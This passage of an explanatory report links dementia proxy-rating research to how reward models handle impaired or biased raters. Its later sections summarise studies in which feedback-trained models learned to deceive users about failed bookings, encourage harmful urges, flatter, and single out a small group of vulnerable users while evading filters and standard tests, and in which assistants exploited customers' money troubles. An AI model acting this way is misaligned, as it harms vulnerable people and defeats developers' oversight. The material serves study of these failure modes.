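For example, a self-report total of 40 and a proxy total of 50 both correspond to 0.866 logits, while a proxy total of 40 corresponds to only 0.257. If a clinic has only a daughter's proxy total of 50 for her father, the table gives 40 as the estimate of his self-report total.

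The ten-point difference between 40 and 50 doesn't measure proxy bias, because the proxy version has three more questions and more than half of its questions don't appear in the self-report version.

Three shared questions worked differently for patients and carers: feeling sad, worrying about forgetting recent things and worrying about making decisions. The researchers did not correct for these differences in the table because their earlier work had found that correcting such questions hardly changed people's scores. But that work analysed the patient and carer versions separately, so it can't have tested corrections for differences between the two groups.

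### What the conversion table can't correct

Suppose the father's quality of life is at 0.866 logits, but his daughter rates him 0.609 logits too low on every question. Her answers will place him at 0.257, and her total will be about 40. An unbiased daughter whose father was at 0.257 would give the same total. The table converts both totals to the same self-report score, which is too low for the first father.

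The check in step 5 can't detect carers who are equally gloomy about everything, because it looks for questions on which they are gloomier than in their other answers. In the two-rater model, this means θ and b_p again can't be estimated separately.

The table therefore converts between two sets of questions, and it corrects for the rater only if carers have no overall bias compared with patients. Smith and colleagues present it as a reliable way to estimate the missing self-report, which seems too strong. They don't compare each carer's converted score with what the patient actually reported, which would test the claim directly.

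Anchoring on patients' answers also makes self-report the standard. If many patients don't realise how much they forget, the position of the question about forgetting will reflect their lack of insight, and the table will contain the same distortion. Anchoring on carers' answers would have built in the carers' distortions instead.

Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the score is meant to measure. The DEMQOL includes questions about worry, and a man who is unaware of his forgetting can truthfully say it doesn't worry him. His answer is good evidence of how he feels, but a poor guide to how much trouble his memory causes.

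Smith and colleagues also conclude that patients and carers are reporting on the same thing. As part of the evidence, they estimated quality of life separately from the 23 self-report questions and the 26 proxy questions, and the two estimates differed significantly in only 11 cases (0.46%). That implies about 2,400 comparisons, more than twice the number of carers, so the test seems to have compared two estimates from each respondent's own answers, using question sets that share 12 questions. This is evidence that the questions measure the same thing, but not that patients and carers agree.

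The sample also limits the table's use. Everyone in it was attending a memory clinic for the first time, and only about half later received a diagnosis of dementia. Hendriks, Smith and Black (2019), in *DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy*, repeated the Rasch analysis with 441 people who did have a diagnosis and 342 carers, and got very similar results, but they analysed each version separately and did not retest the conversion. Nobody knows whether the conversion works in severe dementia, when self-reports are most often missing.

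### Adding a third informant

Suppose a nurse also rates the same patients and gives them an average of 33.0. There are now three biases to estimate but only two independent gaps between the averages, because the third gap follows from the other two. If the nurse is unbiased, patients rate themselves 1.2 points too high and daughters rate them 3.0 too low. If the nurse rates them 2 points too high, patients are 3.2 too high and daughters only 1.0 too low. Even with ten informants, there would be one more bias than there are independent gaps.

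A third informant is more useful for finding out whose ratings best track the differences between patients. If the three raters' errors are unrelated, the share of variation in self-reports that reflects the true state is:

(r_self,daughter × r_self,nurse) / r_daughter,nurse

where r is the correlation between two raters. Say self-reports correlate at 0.3 with each of the others, and daughters and nurses correlate at 0.35. The true share is then 0.26 for self-reports and 0.35 for each of the two proxies, so the patients look like the worst informants.

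That conclusion depends heavily on the raters' errors being unrelated. Daughters and nurses talk to each other, and both see the patient from outside. If their ratings would correlate at only 0.20 without these shared influences, the true share rises to 0.45 for patients and falls to 0.20 for the proxies, which reverses the ranking. Two proxies who make the same mistakes can outvote a patient who is right, and the same could happen if a developer checked users' ratings against two AI judges with similar training.

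Informants should therefore differ in ways that are likely to make their errors differ. Child psychologists seem to have developed this idea further than dementia researchers. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz et al., 2022) describes the Satellite Model, which Kraemer and colleagues proposed in 2003. The model is named after satellite navigation, which can't fix a position if all the satellites are in the same place.

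The model sorts informants by perspective (the person themselves or someone else) and by context (for example, at home or elsewhere). A parent observes the child at home, a teacher observes the child at school, and the child experiences both settings firsthand. Comparing parent with teacher shows the effect of context, and comparing the child with the two adults shows the effect of perspective. For a man with dementia, the informants could be the man himself, the daughter he lives with and a worker at his day centre.

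Researchers then use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of ratings that capture the most variation. If the informants are well chosen, one combination should reflect what all three agree on, a second the difference between contexts, and a third the difference between perspectives.

Charamut and colleagues tested the model with 134 adolescents, using surveys about social anxiety and related problems. The informants were the adolescents, their parents, and observers who watched videos of the adolescents talking to research staff posing as unfamiliar teenagers. Across six surveys, the combinations were highly consistent (0.90 for what the informants shared, 0.84 for context and 0.83 for perspective, where 1 is the maximum). The three combinations also related differently to other measures.

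These results support the model for anxious adolescents, but applying it to dementia still has two problems. Principal component analysis works with differences from the average, so it can't show whether everyone's ratings are too high. Also, only the patient has the inside view, so the perspective component would combine his lost insight with knowledge that nobody else has, such as how much his hip hurts.

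Raters who disagree can also both be right. Charamut and colleagues cite evidence that when a parent reports disruptive behaviour and a teacher doesn't, the child often does behave badly with parents and not with other adults. A man with dementia might be content at his day centre and miserable at home, and averaging reports from the two places would hide the difference.

An alternative, the trifactor model, splits each answer into a part shared by all informants, a part that reflects the rater's outlook and a part specific to the question. Researchers can then test which part a rater's own mood affects. If a carer's depression is associated with lower ratings from everybody, the patient may really be worse off, but if it affects only that carer's ratings, bias is more likely. The earlier comparison of distressed staff with relatives used the same logic.

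The thesis *Bias versus Context Models for Integrating Multi-Informant Reports of Youth Mental Health* found that both types of model fitted data from 134 adolescents satisfactorily. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether a rater's distinctive view reflects bias or real knowledge.

### Facts and earlier ratings

We can calculate both raters' biases from an outside fact, but not from extra opinions, because the fact supplies the true value missing from the two-rater model. Suppose the father says he needed no help with washing last week, his daughter says he needed it on six days, and a reliable care record shows two. He understated his need for help by two days, and she overstated it by four.

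This works for washing because someone can count it. There is no such count for quality of life as a whole, and a rater's bias on one subject may not carry over to another. Observations of pain or restraint can show whether ratings vary with something real, but converting them into the "correct" number of QOL-AD points also requires judging how much pain or restraint matters.

Earlier ratings help in a different way. Say the father rated his life 1 point higher than his daughter did when he was diagnosed, and 5 points higher three years later. The gap has grown by 4 points:

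change in gap = change in b_s − change in b_p

If the father had full insight at diagnosis and his self-report was unbiased, his daughter's bias was −1. If her bias hasn't changed since, his is now +4. The ratings would fit equally well if his bias had stayed at zero and exhaustion had pushed hers to −5. Measuring her caregiving burden both times would help show which explanation is more plausible. He may also have adapted to his condition and begun to judge by a different standard.

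Researchers have to collect earlier ratings while people can still give them. An AI system would have to keep a user's early preferences to compare with later ones, although people with dementia, like anyone else, can change their minds for good reasons.

### When behaviour is the only evidence

AI researchers face a more general version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that you can't tell a person's wants from their mistakes by their behaviour alone, and argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

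They describe a person using two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The result is a policy, π, which states what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose the father always prefers AI answers that tell him he doesn't need a pill reminder. At least four explanations fit:

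| What he wants (R) | How he chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| To manage without reminders | He picks what he wants |
| To take his pills on time | He overestimates his memory and picks the wrong answer |
| Nothing in particular | He picks this kind of answer out of habit |
| To have a reminder | He reliably picks the opposite of what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

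Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they construct three absurd explanations that are very short:

- The person wants nothing. Every reward is zero, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for whatever action they take and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the highest.
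- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for whatever action they take and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the lowest.

Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations need only this description and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length.

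Even a sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. Define −p as the planner that takes a reward function, reverses its sign and then does what p would do. Reversing the sign twice changes nothing:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Two explanations fit the same behavior equally well. Either a man pursues what he wants fairly well, or he wants the opposite and makes exactly the mistakes that lead him to act this way. The second explanation is only slightly longer than the first.

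The last step of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the strength of this bias for each person and product. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's judgment can depend on the order of the questions.

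### Objections to the result

The conjecture is the weakest part. A reasonable explanation may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might represent their goals and how they pursue them. In that case the reasonable explanation would be about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would no longer count against it. But the sign-reversed explanation would still be almost exactly as simple as the reasonable one.

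Similar reasoning also seems to count against using simplicity as a guide in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and someone could always propose a "law" that just lists everything that happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics. One reply is that a theory can predict events well even if it separates laws from starting conditions in a strange way, and a model can likewise predict the father's choices well even if it separates his wishes from his mistakes in a strange way. But a developer who wants to help him needs the right separation, to serve his wishes without copying his mistakes.

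People also work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and what people are likely to want.

If we assume only that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out that the father always picks the opposite of what he wants. But he may still want independence or misjudge his memory, since either is compatible with his being sensible about most other things.

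Looking at how someone reaches a decision may also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better cards. Both motives lead her to stay in, but through different calculations. With a human brain, though, someone would still have to work out which processes represent goals and which represent beliefs.

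Preference-based training also makes a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula treats whatever raters choose more often as what they prefer, so the father's consistent choice would count as a wish to manage without reminders. Even if he were modeled as a less consistent rater, his choice would still count as a preference rather than a mistake.

A developer could instead show him a record of the pills he missed and ask again. If he then chose the reminder, most people would say his earlier choice was a mistake. They would be assuming that people's choices are closer to what they want when they know the relevant facts. That assumption is reasonable, but no amount of data about his choices could prove it.

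## How reward models treat unreliable raters

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters follow the same ranking equally closely. Developers can relax this assumption by adding a number for rater consistency, β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

With β at 1, this is the ordinary formula. If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, raters with different values of β choose A this often:

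| β | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0 | 50% |

Lowering β towards zero moves the modelled probability that a rater picks the better answer towards 50%, but never below it. A low β can represent someone who is confused, distracted or clicking at random, but not someone who reliably picks the worse answer. It may also represent someone who has no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people sometimes respond without having any underlying preference, and their choices would look much the same as a confused rater's.

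Some models allow β to be negative. At −1, the rater would choose A only 27% of the time. But a single β for every subject doesn't suit people who have lost insight into some subjects and not others. Suppose the father picks the better of two jokes 73% of the time but picks the better answer about pill reminders only 27% of the time, with a true reward gap of 1 point in both cases. If he rates equal numbers of each, he is right half the time overall, and the best-fitting β is zero, which would treat all his choices as random.

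Liu and colleagues note this limitation and describe methods that let β vary with the type of question. The father could then have a β of 1 for jokes and −1 for reminders, though his choices alone can't show that the β for reminders should be negative.

Another approach, used in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), separates how carefully raters choose from how much they know. Each rater has their own estimate of the rewards, and β measures how closely they follow it. If the reminder is truly 1 point better, but the father thinks it is 0.5 points worse and has a β of 6, he will choose it only 5% of the time. The model can therefore represent a confident mistake. But it assumes that raters' estimates scatter evenly around the truth. That assumption is wrong if loss of insight makes people overrate their memory more often than they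 underrate it.

### One disagreement, four treatments

Suppose answer A recommends a pill reminder and answer B says the user doesn't need one. Ninety percent of raters prefer A with probability 0.70. The other ten percent have lost insight into their memory problems and prefer A with probability 0.05. Developers have four main ways to handle this.

| Treatment | Main assumption | What happens when impaired raters choose B |
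|---|---|---|
| Pool all raters | Differences between raters are random error | Their choices count like anyone else's |
| Estimate each rater's competence | There is one true ranking, and most raters roughly follow it | Their choices count for less, or even as votes for A |
| Treat bad labels as outliers | Bad labels are rare | Their choices have limited influence |
| Fit separate rewards | Each group's choices show what is good for that group | Their choices decide what they receive |

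### Pooling everyone's choices

After pooling, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635. The safe answer still gets the higher reward, but the gap is 0.55, compared with 0.85 from the majority's choices alone.

The safe answer, A, wins only because the impaired group is small. Its members prefer B much more strongly than the other raters prefer A, so B would win once the impaired group made up about 31% of raters. It could easily reach that share in an app designed for people with dementia.

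In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of pooling ratings that depend on hidden context, their term for anything missing from the data that affects the ratings, such as the rater's identity or state of mind. They proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. When every pair of answers is compared equally often, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins.

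If the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, this ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, because a vote doesn't show how much is at stake for the voter. In one example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% each gain 10. The average benefit is +1.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against including the information.

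Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings that were not labeled by type. The answers' text explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture, a drop that showed something unrecorded was affecting the ratings.

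Judging each answer by the low end of its range also made the reward model less likely to score harmful answers higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, this happened 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range of scores could also flag answers about pill reminders as disputed, but would not show whose judgment was impaired.

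### Estimating each rater's competence

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards together with each rater's β, which measures how closely the rater's choices follow those rewards. Their method doesn't need questions with known answers. The algorithm alternates between using the current rewards to estimate each β and using the β values to improve the rewards. Consistent raters gain influence, and a choice by a rater with a negative β counts as evidence against the chosen option.

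Doubling all the rewards and halving every β would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale of the rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β would also leave the predictions unchanged, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Methods of this kind therefore need a further assumption, usually that the majority is right.

In the pill-reminder example, the algorithm would probably give the impaired group a negative β if they rated nothing else. It would then count their votes for B as evidence for A. That helps if they are mistaken about their memory, but if they have good reasons for refusing a reminder, it reverses their wishes.

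Shejole and colleagues tested their method on about 250,000 judgments of which of two people looked older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for ordinary pooling. On a smaller set of judgments about which text was harder to read, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%. The gain on faces may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed easy questions. When the researchers added artificial bad raters, up to 44% of the total, methods that estimate raters' competence remained much more accurate than pooling. Unlike age, though, a person's wish to manage without reminders is not a fact that someone can check.

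Two other models represent bias more directly. FactorBT accounts for irrelevant features, such as an answer's position on the screen, so it would suit raters who tend to pick the last option. BARP gives each rater a bonus or penalty for a whole category of items. If the reminder is truly 1 point better but the father gives reassuring answers a 2-point bonus, he will choose the reminder 27% of the time.

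BARP's form is well suited to a systematic misjudgment, but someone has to name the category in advance. If every rater gives reassuring answers a 2-point bonus, moving that bonus into the reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so the reward can include a shared bias as if it were quality.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) replaces β with a table of probabilities for each rater. The table shows how often the rater says "first answer", "second answer" or "tie" when each of these is the true preference. It can represent a rater who says "tie" too often or favours whichever answer comes first, but not one who goes wrong only about pill reminders, because it doesn't distinguish between topics.

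The method averages each rater's chances of being right to get a reliability score, and it gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. If two raters with scores of 0.9 choose A and one with a score of 0.6 chooses B, A gets 75% of the weighted vote. The agreement measure is 0.19, where 1 means unanimity. A final scaling step gives evenly split comparisons half weight, so they still affect training.

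Reliability here means agreement with the other raters, so the method shares the weakness of insight questionnaires that treat the carer's answers as correct.

### Treating bad labels as rare outliers

R3M, a method that Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed, looks for bad labels instead of bad raters. It adds a correction, δ, to each comparison:

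P(the recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A large correction lets the model fit a rater's choice without giving the chosen answer a high score. Training penalizes corrections, so most stay at zero.

Suppose the chosen answer's current reward is 2 points below the rejected one's. In ordinary training, a label's pull on the rewards equals the predicted probability of the opposite choice, here 0.88. With a penalty of 0.3, R3M gives this label a correction of about 2.85, which reduces the pull to 0.3. The penalty caps any label's pull, however improbable the label is under the current rewards.

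This limits the influence of extreme labels but can also exaggerate the majority's view. With the same penalty and no other data, R3M would learn a reward gap of about 1.6 in the pill-reminder example. That is larger than both the pooled gap of 0.55 and the majority's own gap of 0.85, because the method treats some ordinary disagreement as error.

Bukharin and colleagues proved a limit on R3M's error in a simplified setting. Apart from constants, the squared error in the rewards is at most:

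4s/n + Cm/n

Here n is the number of labels, s is the number of bad ones, m is the number of prompt-and-answer combinations and C is a constant. If 100 labels are bad, the first term is 0.04 with 10,000 labels and 0.0004 with a million. But if impaired raters supply a tenth of the labels, s grows in proportion to n, and the term stays at 0.4 however many labels developers collect.

The guarantee therefore ensures accurate rewards only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the data. Occasional misclicks might meet this requirement in a well-run project, but an impairment that affects a steady share of raters does not. The formula is only an upper limit, so R3M might still work reasonably well with a fixed share of impaired raters, though the proof doesn't guarantee it.

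*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) covers the case where a fixed share of the data, ε, is bad, but its guarantee allows some error that more data won't remove. Under one of its conditions, the limit on that error is proportional to ε^(1/4), so cutting the bad share from 10% to 1% would reduce the limit by less than half.

R3M's experiments show how much damage clear labeling mistakes can do. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on artificial preferences and reversed the labels on the pairs where one option was most obviously better. The table shows the performance of HalfCheetah, a running robot, as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieved.

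| Labels reversed | Ordinary training | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| About 12% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| About 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Both methods failed almost completely when a quarter of the labels were reversed. The robot data are very different from ratings of AI answers, but people with impaired insight could also misjudge cases that look obvious to everyone else.

In real human ratings of text, R3M corrected 1.2% of labels for dialogue and 10.8% for summaries. An AI judge agreed with the raters less often on those labels than on the others, which suggests that many were mistakes, although some could have been sincere choices that were unusual by the standards of both the reward model and the judge.

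### Separate rewards for different people

Developers can also use reward models that score the same answer differently for different people, instead of looking for one ranking that suits everyone. The models Liu and colleagues describe do this by combining information about the rater with features of the answer. They treat disagreement as a difference in what people want rather than as error.

A standard reward model can do something similar without anyone intending it, because its input includes the user's message as well as the answer. For example, if people in the impaired group ask the same question several times, the model can learn that users who write like this prefer reassurance. The reward gap for those users is then ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94.

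Optimisation makes the difference more extreme. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the drift penalty, τ, is 0.5. The exact solution to the penalised objective then squares the raters' odds. The impaired group prefers A at odds of 1 to 19, so the trained model gives them A at odds of 1 to 361.

| Reward used | Reward gap, A − B | How often the trained model gives A |
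|---|---|---|
| Pooled, for everyone | 0.55 | 75% |
| Separate, for the majority | 0.85 | 84% |
| Separate, for the impaired group | −2.94 | 0.3% |

A test that averaged over all users would miss the problem. With separate rewards, the share of users who get the safe answer rises from 75% to 76%, because the improvement for the majority outweighs the near-total loss for the impaired group. Real training may stop well short of the exact solution, and experiments are needed to show whether models learn to single out vulnerable users.

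The calculation is the same whether or not the minority is wrong. People whose carers hand them their pills might also prefer B 95% of the time, and giving them A only 0.3% of the time would serve them well. Liu and colleagues say the central challenge is deciding whether to estimate an average reward, a group's reward, a personal reward or some robust combination.

### Ratings that depend on the rater's state

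A fixed β or a personal reward treats a rater as the same from one day to the next, but people's judgment can vary with tiredness, distress or, in Lewy body dementia, fluctuations in the illness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* represents this by letting rewards depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The reward model doesn't observe the rater's state s, so it learns from an average over all the states raters were in. If 20% of ratings come from people in a distressed state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall rate of choosing that kind of answer rises by 3 points. Like other systematic errors, this shift doesn't go away with more ratings.

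Shared conditions cause a separate problem. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for grouped data is:

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9

Dividing 1,000 by 20.9 gives the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the result much less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent raters. By inference, ratings from many residents of a few care homes could have the same weakness, since residents of one home share staff, routines and mealtimes.

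The paper is about paid annotators, not people with dementia. It suggests that prolonged stress, for example from reading disturbing material, may lead annotators to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data on whether the effect exists. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it among these raters.

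If the effect exists, ordinary quality checks could miss it. Developers often test a reward model on ratings they kept out of training, but if those ratings come from the same stressed raters, a biased model will predict them well.

The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of the openly available model Tulu 3 8B and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. It would compare answers to prompts about grief or loneliness with answers to neutral prompts. The pilot would test whether the measures work, but not whether raters' states caused any pattern in the answers. According to the paper, a causal test would need data on individual raters or controlled experiments, such as comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions.

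### When training amplifies a bias

A biased reward does not always produce a more biased model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief:

change in chance of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the original model's chance of agreeing with the user. Across the answers that model might give, m₁ is the average of e^(r/τ) over those that agree, m₀ is the average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement becomes more common only if m₁ is greater than m₀.

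The factor p(1 − p) means that how often the original model agreed matters too. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1 point higher than correcting ones, and τ is 0.5. A model that originally agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time, while one that originally agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 7% of the time.

Gentle optimisation makes agreeing answers more common if their average reward is higher than that of other answers, and less common if it is lower. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional rewards can make agreement more common even when its average reward is lower.

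The paper also traces the reward gap to raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap, which depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose that in nine out of ten such pairs, raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where the correction is excellent, they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction even though raters tend to prefer agreement in most pairs.

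The researchers tested how often agreeing with the user earns a higher reward than correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

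They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers agreed with users more often on questions where agreement got the higher reward, and less often where correction did. The same training can therefore reduce flattery on some questions and increase it on others, and an overall average could hide the increase. The questions were mostly general knowledge, so the results don't show how often agreement gets the higher reward when users ask about their own memory or health.

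The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If agreeing answers all score 1 point higher than correcting ones, a 1-point penalty is the smallest that stops training from increasing agreement, but it wouldn't reduce agreement below the original model's level. The researchers did not test the penalty in training. Using it also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone to decide which beliefs are false. The father can't make that decision about his own memory if he has lost insight into it.

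The researchers suspect that training will produce more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people may favour answers that match their misconceptions. They did not test this, but it would apply to every thumbs-up from a user. Separate raters are less likely to share a particular user's misconception, although they may still prefer the answer that sounds more supportive.

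## What happens when models are trained on vulnerable users' feedback

An AI model trained on users' ratings of its answers to their own messages can learn what pleases each kind of user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated how serious the harm can be when some users reward harmful answers.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, and then started again with the updated model. Their training method works on single ratings, so nobody had to compare two answers. They used four settings:

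| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as using drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after doing it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
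| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved harmfully in most of these conversations, but harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training.

### Targeting 2% of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings. That is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. As few as 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The other users came across as independent and gave more sensible ratings.

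The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the exploitable users and treated nearly everyone else normally. It could distinguish the two groups using clues in their messages. It still targeted the exploitable users when the user descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other clues.

Some simple algebra shows why a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful answer raises approval by g among a share s of users and lowers it by l among the rest. If the model can't tell the groups apart, giving everyone the harmful answer pays only when:

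s × g > (1 − s) × l

With s at 2%, the gain per exploitable user would have to exceed 49 times the loss per ordinary user. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can give the harmful answer only to exploitable users and gain s × g without losing approval from ordinary users. A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but the harmful answer still earns more approval from that group. The same effect occurred in the earlier example of separate rewards for an impaired tenth of raters, but here it appeared in an actual training run.

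Targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users were exploitable and a model gave harmful answers to nine in ten of them and to nobody else, only 1.8% of its answers would be harmful. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the model from the 2% experiment, and it scored no differently from the original model. Those tests presumably contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

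This suggests that a chatbot could learn to recognise people with dementia in the same way, from repeated questions or confusion about the date, without being told who has a diagnosis.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The safety examples probably taught the model how to behave in general, while users' ratings still rewarded harmful answers in particular conversations. The model did score better on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

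They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, written principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline answers that got through. This could happen if each borderline answer was slightly more encouraging than the one before, so that training kept moving the model in the same direction.

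In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to recognise the harm. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from travelling instead. A traveller discovers a false confirmation at the airport, but someone who decides not to go because of a remark about the weather may never find out that the booking system had failed.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a version of the therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

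### Evidence from newer models and real people

These experiments show what training can do if some users give exploitable ratings, but they don't measure how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small by 2026 standards. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real vulnerable people, which would be hard to justify ethically.

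The Meta experiment is the closest real-world equivalent, because real users supplied the heart reactions. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering its training data reduced the bias against refusals only slightly. The researchers broke down their results by type of conversation rather than type of user, so they could easily have missed any targeting of vulnerable people.

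More recent models can use a disclosed weakness against someone. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with hidden instructions to promote an option they would not normally recommend. In one case, a customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without hidden instructions, the assistant always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

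Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The experiment tested the effect of instructions rather than training on ratings, and none of the customers had dementia. The customers most comparable to people with dementia were probably those who admitted that they didn't understand how such things worked. The open models exploited that admission slightly less often than they exploited a claim to understand.

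There is also evidence that ordinary preference data contains only a weak push towards flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly answers agreed with users in three large sets of human ratings. They then subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one:

| Ratings | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
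|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters who also wrote the requests) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing models) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters from five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

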